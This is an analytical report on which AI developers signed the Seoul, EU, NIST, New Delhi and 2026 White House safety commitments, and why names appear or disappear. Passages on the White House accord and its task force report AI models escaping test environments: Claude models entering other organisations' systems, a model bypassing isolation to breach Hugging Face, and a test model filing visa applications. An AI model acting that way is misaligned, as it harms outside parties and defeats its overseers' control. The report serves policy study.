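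That same month Mistral said it would sign the EU code of practice. The two decisions are compatible, since a company can want a law delayed and still want the easiest way to comply with it.

The Seoul commitments offered Mistral no such benefit, but they carried no legal penalty. Staying off a list that included OpenAI, Google and Meta might have looked odd for a company that presented itself as their European rival. There is little sign that Mistral was enthusiastic. Thirteen of the sixteen signatories had a representative or adviser quoted in the Seoul press release, but Mistral, Naver and Samsung did not. Mistral was also among the companies that missed the deadline for a safety framework.

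Mistral's absence from the American lists has at least two plausible causes. It had no model on the market when the White House announced its first two rounds of commitments, and its first model came out about two weeks after the second. It is also French, and nearly all the White House signatories were American. The exceptions, Cohere and Stability AI, joined in the broad second round, and only Apple signed after that. The evidence is consistent with the White House never having asked Mistral to sign, and there is no known case of Mistral refusing.

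### The other newcomers

The remaining newcomers had less in common with one another than xAI and Mistral did. Some aimed to build the strongest general-purpose models they could, while others mainly wanted models for a particular language or their own products. The table includes MiniMax but omits Nvidia, which had signed the White House commitments in 2023, and 01.AI, which later changed strategy.

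| Organisation | What it trained when it joined | What it had trained since, by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| G42 (UAE) | Jais, a family of Arabic and English language models, with partners | Larger Jais models |
| Technology Innovation Institute (UAE) | Falcon, including an open model with 180 billion parameters | Falcon 3 and Falcon-H1, families of much smaller models |
| Naver (South Korea) | HyperCLOVA X, a general-purpose model with a focus on Korean | HyperCLOVA X Think, a reasoning model, and small open models |
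| Samsung Electronics (South Korea) | Gauss, models for text, code and images | Gauss2, mainly for its own staff and products |
| Zhipu AI (China) | GLM-4, a general-purpose model | GLM-4.5 and its successors, with open weights |
| Magic (US) | LTM-2-mini, a coding model that can take in very long inputs | No newer model on public release |
| MiniMax (China) | MiniMax-01, general-purpose models, and character chatbots | M1 and M2, reasoning and coding models with open weights |

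Companies with very different ambitions and output have the same status on the official list. MLex described Magic as explicitly trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, by automating research and coding. That goal suits the Seoul text well, but the company has released very little. The Technology Innovation Institute, which had built one of the largest open models in the world, turned to small models that are cheap to run. Zhipu and MiniMax instead built models that compete more directly with those of the leading American companies.

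Some developers close to the frontier never joined the Seoul list. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis placed Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, just behind Grok 4.6 on its overall index. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max was slightly ahead of Grok 4.6 on a test of banking tasks. Neither company was on the list in June 2026, although their models come much closer to the list's definition of frontier AI than anything from Samsung or the Technology Innovation Institute.

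## Lists that have dropped names: the EU code and the NIST consortium

The British officials who keep the Seoul list have added names but never removed any. The European Commission has removed eight from its list of signatories to the EU code of practice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an AI research consortium whose membership list has changed even more. But hardly any of the names that disappeared from the EU or NIST list belonged to companies on the White House or Seoul lists.

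### What a signature on the EU code does

Every company that provides general-purpose models in the EU must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, whether or not it has signed the code. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also address risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological weapons, hacking and loss of control as examples.

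These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025).

Companies can use the code to meet the duties. Its transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, and Jackson lists training data, licences and energy use among the things a company has to record. The copyright chapter gives practical steps for complying with EU copyright law. The safety and security chapter most resembles the Seoul commitments because it requires a framework for identifying and reducing systemic risks.

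Signing makes compliance easier to prove only for the chapters a company accepts. For the rest, the company must report its own measures to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and explain how they satisfy the Act. In its FAQ, the Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares the company's measures with those in the code. Signatories could also expect smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million.

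A small company has less to gain. The safety chapter is optional if the company has no model with systemic risk and no plans for one. A company that accepts the chapter anyway is supposed to say which of its models the measures will cover. The public list doesn't show which of the smaller signatories did so, so a name on it is weak evidence of any promise about severe risks.

### The eight missing firms

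The Commission published its first list on 1 August 2025. Kroet (2025) reported 26 signatories that day, and saved copies of the Commission's page show how the list changed afterwards. The counts below exclude xAI, which every version lists separately.

| Date of saved copy | Signatories | Changes from the previous copy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | 26 | First copy |
| 17 April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA added; re-inventa appears and Re-AuditIA disappears |
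| 1 August 2026 | 21 | Eight names gone; AI Studio Delta added |
| 9 September 2026 | 21 | None |

The eight missing names are Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. Seven were on the European Commission's list of 4 August 2025, and re-inventa was probably there too, as Re-AuditIA, although the Commission hasn't confirmed that this was a change of name. If re-inventa and Re-AuditIA were separate firms, the list has lost nine names since it began.

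The deletions happened between early February and the end of July 2026, probably after mid-April. The European Commission's page still had 28 names in a copy saved on 17 April, but the text of that copy may have been older, because it doesn't mention the Signatory Taskforce, a forum for companies that have signed the code, which the AI Office had set up on 2 February. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter, counted 29 signatories on 3 February, which matches those 28 plus xAI. By 1 August, the page had 21 names. The names may have been deleted all at once or one at a time.

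The Commission has published no reason. The timing suggests a connection with enforcement, because on 2 August the AI Office gained the power to request information, demand access to models and order recalls (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A firm that had signed mainly for publicity, or that had no general-purpose model, had good reason to leave before then, as did the AI Office to check that everyone on the list belonged there.

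Either explanation is possible, but the evidence for both is circumstantial. Small size alone does not explain the removals, since small developers such as Pleias and Dweve are still listed. Some of the eight may have closed, merged or changed their names. AI Studio Delta could be one of them under a new name, although the Commission's page does not link it to any earlier signatory.

The list lost eight of its 28 names, but none of the eight had signed the White House or Seoul commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had each signed at least one of those and stayed on the EU list, as did xAI. The deletions are therefore poor evidence that frontier developers were abandoning the code. The European Commission's list was the same on 9 September as on 1 August, and no later change was known as of early December.

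A revision of the code could bring more turnover. The AI Office must review the text at least every two years, and the FAQ says that signatories will be "invited to sign the updated code". It doesn't explain what happens to those that don't sign. If the Commission then started a new list, a company could be missing from it without having withdrawn.

### xAI signs one chapter

xAI announced on 31 July 2025, the day before the first list came out, that it would sign the safety and security chapter. Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, quotes the company's statement that it "supports AI safety". But xAI also said that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were an over-reach.

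The Commission responded in a note beneath the list of signatories that xAI will have to demonstrate compliance with the transparency and copyright obligations by "alternative adequate means". xAI's objection to the copyright rules therefore did not exempt it from them. The note was still there in September 2026 and still used the name xAI, two months after the company had become SpaceXAI.

A count of full signatories leaves out xAI but includes small firms that may never build a model covered by the safety chapter. Including xAI makes more sense when comparing the code with the White House and Seoul lists, which are mainly about the risks of powerful models.

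### Meta refuses

Meta had signed the White House and Seoul commitments, but it refused to sign any part of the EU code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025. He said the code created legal uncertainties for model developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

According to Jackson, Kaplan also cited a petition in which 40 large businesses asked the EU to pause the rules. Meta shared the businesses' concern that over-reach would "throttle" the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them.

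A group representing Google, Apple and Meta had asked the EU that month to postpone the Act by at least two years, but Google still signed the code. Mistral also signed, though its chief executive had called for a delay. Meta's objection to the code's content therefore explains its refusal better than a desire for delay does, although Kaplan's reasons are too general to show which measures were decisive.

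The EU turned down the request for a delay. It later postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, but enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models began on schedule. In its FAQ, the Commission warns companies that stay outside the code of closer scrutiny. That warning covers Meta's refusal to sign, but it doesn't address Kaplan's claim that the code goes further than the law.

Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's and xAI's choices suggest that companies were not literally forced. But a company that expects closer scrutiny and larger fines if it refuses is under some pressure to sign, so the code is less voluntary than the White House or Seoul commitments.

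Meta's refusal to sign is unusually well documented. Chinese developers are also missing from the EU list, as *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* noted in February 2026, but none is known to have given a reason.

Meta has since signed a different EU code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories to that code on 18 November, including Meta but not xAI under either of its names. The labelling code has no rules on dangerous capabilities, so signing it did not reverse Meta's earlier decision. But Meta's signature suggests that it objected to the terms of the 2025 code more than to voluntary EU codes in general.

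### Enforcement for signatories and non-signatories

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected providers to have either signed the code or found another way to comply with its three chapters. Companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

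The Commission has scrutinised even full signatories of the code, asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. Officials wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Several civil society groups complained in an open letter, which Uuk also summarises, that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Until it does, the Commission can keep an accurate list of signatories without knowing how well each one follows the code.

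### The consortium that dropped "safety" from its name

NIST announced its AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023 to develop guidelines and methods for measuring AI systems. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and said the consortium would focus on measurement, innovation and adoption.

The consortium's work has changed less than its new name implies. One of the six task groups will draft standards for testing AI systems, another will study evaluation methods, and NIST is restarting a group on chemical and biological security. NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests the consortium had been fairly quiet before then.

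Membership in the NIST consortium is a research partnership, not a safety pledge. Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement (a contract for joint work with a federal agency) and contributes expertise, data or models. Members don't promise to test their models before release or to halt development at a threshold. The list is still useful for comparison because all sixteen White House signatories were on the first version and NIST has revised it since.

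| | February 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries on the list | about 220 | about 190 |
| White House signatories | all 16 | 15; Stability AI is missing |
| Inflection AI | member | member |
| xAI | not on the list | member, as SpaceXAI |
| Hugging Face, Databricks, EleutherAI, Allen Institute | members | not on the list |

The totals leave out much of the turnover. Only about three in five of the organisations on NIST's February 2024 list were also on its list of 20 October 2026. The true losses were probably larger, because the consortium had grown to more than 280 members in between. By comparison, 15 of the 16 White House signatories (94%) remained.

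Inflection was among them, although it had stopped training frontier models. The rules allow this, since a member needs only some relevant expertise or material to contribute.

Hugging Face runs the best-known website for sharing AI models, and Databricks sells data and AI software to businesses. EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI are nonprofits that train models and publish them openly. All four have released models for anyone to download. Meta and Nvidia have too, and both are still members, so the absence of these four doesn't necessarily mean a break between NIST and developers of open models.

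Accenture, Bank of America, Pfizer and Princeton University are also missing, and they have little in common with one another or with EleutherAI, which makes a shared cause even less likely.

Safety researchers also did not leave in large numbers when the word "safety" disappeared. METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and the Center for AI Safety, which all work on the risks of advanced AI, are on both lists. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on those risks, is only on the second.

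### Why a name might be missing from NIST's list

The membership renewal process may be a more ordinary explanation. Existing members didn't have to reapply in 2026, but they did have to sign an amendment. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the agency sent draft amendments to all original members with active agreements. An organisation could be missing because its agreement had already ended, because it chose not to sign the amendment, or because the paperwork was unfinished in October. NIST has set no deadline for new applications, so some of the missing organisations may return.

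Stability AI's membership had been less secure from the start. The February 2024 list marks it as one of only five "Provisional Members", a term the list does not define. Stability AI may never have completed a full agreement, in which case there would have been nothing to amend. But two of the other four provisional members, the Coalition for Health AI and Thomson Reuters, are on the later list, so the label didn't rule out staying.

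Some companies remain on the list under different names, so a search for exact matches would wrongly report them as departures. Thomson Reuters now appears under W, as West Publishing Corporation, with the familiar name in brackets. Nvidia has become "NVIDIA Public Sector, Inc.", and xAI's entry begins with "SpaceXAI LLC".

Current members can do little to clear up such questions in public, because the amended agreement limits what they may say about the consortium to one standard paragraph. That paragraph describes the consortium's purpose and states that NIST endorses no product. Members must also send NIST a draft of any opinion piece before publishing it.

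## The two lists drawn up in 2026: New Delhi and the White House accord

In 2026 two governments started new lists of companies instead of adding to the old ones. India announced the first in February, at the summit that followed those in Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris. President Trump published the second in September, with six signatories. The two lists carry very different commitments, and only the September commitments are mainly about severe risks.

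### New Delhi: usage data and languages

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments consist of two promises. Companies will share aggregated insights into how people use AI, and they will work on evaluating their models in more languages.

"Aggregated" means that a company shares totals and patterns but keeps individual conversations private. It might report what share of its users in a country ask for help with programming or schoolwork. Multilingual evaluation checks whether a model that works well in English also works well in languages such as Tamil or Swahili. Both would help a government learn how AI is affecting its workers and whether its citizens are getting a worse product than Americans.

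Neither promise has much to do with safety in the sense used at Seoul. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, thought the Seoul commitments amounted to what Anthropic calls Responsible Scaling Policies, which tie a company's model development to tests for dangerous abilities. A New Delhi signatory doesn't have to set a threshold, protect its model weights or halt anything, and it could keep both promises without ever testing whether its model can help with biological weapons.

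The two promises overlap somewhat with safety. Safeguards tested mainly in English can fail in other languages, so multilingual tests might show that a model refuses a dangerous request in one language and answers it in another. Usage data might also show patterns of misuse. But companies can keep both promises while testing only for fluency and reporting only on harmless uses.

Any developer with a model and some users could also make these promises, even if it is far from the frontier. A small firm that specialises in Indian languages might keep the second promise better than OpenAI would. Being on this list is therefore weak evidence that a company builds frontier models, despite the word "frontier" in the title.

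Unlike the Seoul list, the Asia Group's list of eleven companies may be incomplete, so a company missing from it may still have made the commitments.

### The four layers of the White House accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The title is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #83* (2026). Trump signed an order the same day telling federal agencies to use the term. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the agreement the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The two names almost certainly refer to one agreement, because the signatories and the four main points are the same.

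The accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models. Mascellino describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
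3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved in the first three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

The accord mostly shifts the focus from models and their risks, the main subject of the earlier lists, to who inside and around a company checks its work. The White House commitments of 2023 had no counterpart to the accord's board committee. But none of the accord's four layers requires a company to set a threshold or to stop development, which was the most demanding part of the Seoul text.

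The wording about hacking clearly stems from incidents that three of the six signatories had recently disclosed, in which their models went beyond their test environments. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet during evaluations and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices in the first layer, but that their safeguards did not always work. OpenAI had disclosed that the model behind a breach of Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. A promise to have controls adds little if companies already have them and they sometimes fail. The audits could add more if the auditors are competent and the companies listen to them.

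### Six names beside the seven of July 2023

| Company | White House list, July 2023 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed | Did not sign |
| Microsoft | Signed | Did not sign |
| Inflection AI | Signed | Did not sign |
| Nvidia | Not on the list; signed that September | Signed |
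| xAI | Not on the list | Signed |

Four of the six companies in the accord were also in the first round of White House commitments in 2023. Nvidia joined the Biden administration's list less than two months after that round, while xAI had never been on a White House list of safety commitments before. All six were already on the Seoul list, five from the start and Nvidia since February 2025, so none was making frontier safety commitments for the first time.

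One would expect the first four companies on a list of leading American developers, and xAI had rejoined that group by the summer of 2026. Nvidia stands out because, although it has released its own models, its main business is selling chips to the other five and their competitors.

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House named the same six companies when administration officials met the signatories on 3 December to discuss the accord. The White House listed xAI under the name of its parent, SpaceX.

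### How Zuckerberg's draft became the accord

The White House brought the companies together in 2023, but the 2026 accord seems to have started with one of the signatories. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, summarises reports by Semafor and Politico that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the idea and circulated the draft.

According to Semafor, the idea for the accord came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president the week before the signing. Zuckerberg then discussed possible principles with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and circulated a draft before the White House lunch at which the companies agreed to it. Huang helped gather support among the guests.

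Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the accord's chief architect, though two of them said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Semafor relied on three anonymous sources and Politico on five, and some may be the same people. Still, the two accounts agree on the main point, and nothing in the public record contradicts them.

If the reports are right, they help to explain why Nvidia and Meta signed. Huang's part in shaping the text and recruiting signatories explains Nvidia's presence better than its standing as a model developer does. Meta had objected to the terms of the EU code of practice and refused to sign it in July 2025. Fourteen months later it signed commitments that its own chief executive had reportedly written. The difference in terms is enough to explain the two decisions, whether or not Meta had become more worried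 about safety.

A company could join without sending its chief executive. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was speaking at its developer conference that day.

### Microsoft and Amazon

Stan reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were both at the lunch, but neither company signed. Their absence from the list is therefore more informative than most. Mistral's absence in 2023, for example, may only mean that the White House never contacted it.

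This still doesn't prove that Microsoft or Amazon refused. Zuckerberg sent out his draft before the lunch, but the reports don't establish that the two companies received it, or how long their lawyers had to read it. Bezos stepped down as Amazon's chief executive in 2021 and may not have been the right person to commit the company to anything. Either company may also have objected to a particular term, such as the external auditor, or to adopting a competitor's text.

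Microsoft has cooperated with the administration, so a general reluctance to do so is a poor explanation in its case. In May 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to give the government early versions of their models for testing before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In August, several companies, including Microsoft, went over a separate voluntary framework for model evaluation with the White House, as Fortune (2026) reported. Giving government testers access to models before release is arguably a bigger concession than anything in the accord.

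Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU code in full but did not sign the White House accord, while Meta refused the code and signed the accord. Ranking the three companies by their willingness to make safety commitments would therefore give opposite results depending on which list was used.

Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". The two companies' absence from the accord weakens that claim, because they are among the largest in the industry and, although both were present, neither had joined by early December.

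### The argument over self-policing

Supporters of the accord present it as a way to earn public trust without slowing the technology down. Zuckerberg said the aim was to give Americans and the companies' customers confidence that the technology "works in the way that we intend", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). He said several layers of checks would keep the public from having to rely on a company's own risk reviews. Huang said innovation and safety did not conflict, and that companies would have to invent new technology for both.

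Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, made a more modest case in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). He saw the accord as an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, and pointed out that innovation includes better methods for making models safe. A law requiring today's safety methods could get in the way of better ones.

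Trump argued that outsiders would struggle to police the companies because the models are so complex. It is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", he told reporters. This is a reasonable worry about government inspectors, but the accord's third layer depends on an outsider being able to do that. If an auditor hired by the company can judge whether its controls work, an auditor appointed by the government presumably could too.

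A company's signature on the accord is poor evidence that it thinks self-regulation is enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the best-known advocate of slowing down, signed but called the accord only "a start", and told reporters that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion". By contrast, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu read as a sign that Sacks considered the job done.

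Critics' main objection is that the accord contains no penalties for companies that break it. The White House also announced no means of enforcing it. Robin Jia, a computer scientist also at the University of Southern California, questioned whether the companies' intentions match the public interest, and warned that incidents like the recent hacks will have worse consequences as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" between developers would reduce the risks.

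No federal law was close to passing in September 2026, so supporters can argue that the only alternative to the accord was nothing. Johnson told reporters that the proposals in an earlier House report on AI had become obsolete and that consensus was "elusive", according to Duball. The argument has some merit, but the lack of an alternative is partly the administration's choice, because the president opposes new AI legislation. The accord could also make Congress less likely to act if it calms the public, although its text leaves open the option of a law.

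A second weakness, which gets less attention, is that each company chooses its own auditor and the companies meet among themselves to set the standards. The audit reports go to the company's board, and none of the four layers includes publishing them. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic has hired an auditor, but they may never learn what the auditor found. The Seoul commitments were better in this respect because companies had to publish their safety frameworks.

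Private standards for such audits exist. Deutscher mentions one that the start-up AIUC released in 2025 with input from several AI companies. The accord's signatories could adopt it or write their own, and the value of the third layer will depend heavily on how strict the chosen standard is.

### Officials and deadlines

The objection that the accord has no enforcer has weakened since the day it was signed. Trump said that day that he would name someone to oversee it and that a committee of about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise". A body was in place within weeks, though its powers over the companies are unclear.

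Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) describes the first official meeting of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It met on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Another member, Emil Michael of the defence department, is building a system through which companies would warn the government early about breaches and hacks.

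The task force's leaders told AI companies that late notification and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, so it is unclear what the leaders would do to a company that ignored them.

In December the accord acquired its first dates. Stan listed them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026):

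| Date | What each of the six companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to oversee the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee meet and review whether the company is keeping to the accord |

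These dates address part of the criticism. The public will know early in 2027 whether each company has announced its plan, and missing a deadline it had just agreed to in front of the White House would embarrass a company. But the commitments remain voluntary, and the last one is only an aim. Auditors also have no date by which they must finish an audit, so a company could meet every deadline in the table before anyone outside it had assessed any of its controls.

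The administration does have ways to pressure a developer. In June 2026 it effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on their security before letting them return, Fortune reported. A company that disregarded the accord might reasonably fear something similar. But this isn't the same as enforcing the accord, because the government used those powers before the accord existed and could use them against a company that had kept every promise in it, or against Microsoft and Amazon, which made no promises.

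### Beside the 2023 commitments

The accord covers much less ground than the White House commitments of 2023, and goes further on the little that it does cover.

| Subject | Commitments of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Red-teaming | Monitoring in training and in use |
| Checks by outsiders | Outside red-teamers and rewards for reporting flaws | An external auditor or evaluator |
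| The board | No role | An independent committee |
| Public reports on new models | Yes | Not in the four layers |
| Protecting unreleased weights | Yes | Not in the four layers |
| Watermarks and similar labels | Yes | Not in the four layers |
| Research on social risks | Yes | Not in the four layers |

A company can keep both sets of promises, since nothing in the accord's four layers conflicts with the 2023 commitments. Those commitments were meant to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the accord is not a regulation. The better reading is that both remain in effect, and that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have now made both.

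Officials are following up on the accord, which has a working group and a set of dates. Nobody in government is known to be checking on the promises of 2023, so the White House would be less likely to contact a signatory that quietly stopped working on watermarks than one that failed to hire an auditor.

If Congress turned the accord into law, a company might argue that regulation on substantially the same issues was in force and that all eight of its 2023 commitments had lapsed. These include commitments on watermarks and public reports, which the accord's four layers leave out. The law could also end the commitments of the eleven companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, that signed only the Biden-era text and never joined the accord.

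## Companies that stopped training frontier models: Inflection and others

Three of the seven companies that made the White House commitments in July 2023 did not sign the 2026 accord. Two of them, Amazon and Microsoft, are still among the largest companies in AI. The third, Inflection AI, had stopped training frontier models more than two years earlier. It has not announced a withdrawal from the White House or Seoul commitments, and neither government has removed its name, so it remains a dormant signatory of both.

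| Date | What happened at Inflection | Its place on the lists |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | It was training its own models, with $1.3 billion raised that year | Joined the White House list |
| 7 March 2024 | It released Inflection-2.5, its strongest model so far | No change |
| 19 March 2024 | Two of its three founders and most of its staff left for Microsoft | No change |
| 20 May 2024 | It announced a new management team | No change |
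| 21 May 2024 | | Joined the Seoul list |
| 26 August 2024 | It announced limits on free use of its chatbot | No change |
| Early 2025 | Its chief executive ruled out competing to build the largest systems | No change |
| 21 July 2026 | It launched a research arm and new consumer products | No change |

### A frontier developer in 2023

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. Its main product was Pi, a free chatbot designed as a friendly companion, which ran on models that Inflection trained itself. *Why Microsoft’s surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection* (Robison, 2024) reports that Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and reached a valuation of $4 billion. The company also worked with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave on what it called "one of the largest computing clusters in the world".

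Few people would have questioned Inflection AI's place on the first White House list. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, grouped it with OpenAI and Anthropic as one of three AI labs on the list, alongside four established technology giants. Inflection said in *The precautionary principle* (2023), published on the day of the announcement, that the signatories would take a precautionary approach to "the development of the very largest AI models".

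Inflection AI's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety*, written after the signing, describes red-teaming by mental health professionals and an investigation into whether the company's models posed a biosecurity risk. The company planned to extend this work to chemical, radiological and nuclear risks.

In March 2024, Inflection released Inflection-2.5, which it said approached GPT-4's performance with 40% as much computing power for training. Willison (2024) wrote that, if this was true, the model belonged in the same class as GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 and Mistral Large. Twelve days after the release, most of the people who had built it were leaving for Microsoft.

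### What Microsoft paid for

Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024) announced that Suleyman and Simonyan were leaving to start a consumer AI division at Microsoft, and that Inflection would now concentrate on adapting models for businesses. Most of the staff were leaving too, which the announcement did not mention.

Microsoft did not buy the company. It made what is often called a licence-and-hire deal, in which a large company hires a start-up's leaders and licenses its technology but leaves the start-up in its owners' hands. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), investigated the deal. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes five parts:

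- Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team.
- It paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, which left Inflection free to use the technology and license it to others.
- It paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
- It increased a line of credit that it already provided to Inflection.
- It agreed that some of its new employees would give Inflection technical support for a transition period.

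The CMA removed the prices from the published decision. Bloomberg reported them as $620 million for the licence and about $30 million for the waiver, in an article carried by the South China Morning Post (*Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*). Inflection had about 70 employees before the deal. A Microsoft spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the payment was needed to make Inflection's investors whole and to prevent lawsuits over trade secrets. Microsoft denied structuring the deal this way to avoid a challenge from antitrust regulators.

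Microsoft argued that it had only hired people who chose to leave Inflection, as any employer may, and that Inflection still owned its products and controlled their future. But the CMA found that Microsoft had "substantively acquired" Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots. It reasoned that AI technology goes out of date quickly, so a licence or patent is worth little without a team to keep improving the product.

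The CMA's account is more convincing because it drew on internal documents from both companies, and because the agreement on technical support suggests that Inflection's new staff could not easily run the technology alone. The CMA still cleared the deal, because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. In February 2024, Pi ranked tenth among 14 chatbots by visits from the UK.

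British merger law defines an enterprise by its activities, whatever legal entity carries them out, so the CMA could treat Inflection's model-building as having moved to Microsoft. The lists of safety commitments include only company names, and Inflection kept its name, so the lists don't show that move.

### On the Seoul list two months later

Inflection announced its new management team on 20 May 2024, and the British and South Korean governments published the Seoul list the next day. The press release quoted the company, so officials had not simply copied its name from an older list. Inflection was therefore already moving away from the frontier when it joined the Seoul list, whereas it became dormant on the White House list only after signing.

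No one has publicly explained why the governments included Inflection. They may have settled the list before the deal, or thought that a company with a model close to GPT-4 still qualified. Inflection had reason to want a place because it needed to persuade business customers that it was still a serious developer, and being named beside OpenAI and Google would have helped.

A year later, Inflection's new chief executive, Sean White, still called it "one of the seven companies that is a leader in building these frontier models" in Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year*. White did not explain the number, but it matches the number of companies in the first round of White House commitments.

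### From the frontier to fine-tuning

Inflection did not stop training altogether. Later in 2024, it launched a new family of models for businesses (McKay, *Inflection AI Unveils Enterprise Offering with New Inflection 3.0 Models*). Tech Brew's interviewer reminded White of his statement elsewhere that the company was no longer focused on next-generation frontier models. White replied that it was still producing models with more parameters than its earlier ones, and that they had "competitive scores".

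He ruled out joining the companies building systems with 500,000 or a million GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and called the race towards artificial general intelligence "a distraction for us". A larger model can still be far behind the leaders, so this position fits the definition of giving up frontier training, which means training new models from scratch to try to match the most capable ones.

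The company's use of computing power supports the same conclusion. Within days of the Microsoft deal, it was trying to offload some of its capacity and get a partial refund from CoreWeave, according to Bloomberg's sources. In August 2024 it limited free use of Pi, partly to reduce the load on its GPUs. White told Axios that some users were sending many messages a minute for hours at a time (*Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot*). Until shortly before then, Inflection had considered phasing out the consumer version.

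Inflection kept Pi running and has since returned to the consumer market. On 21 July 2026, it introduced Pi Journeys, a service for people going through changes such as becoming a parent or a carer (Inflection AI, 2026). It also gave Pi new tools for reminders and shopping.

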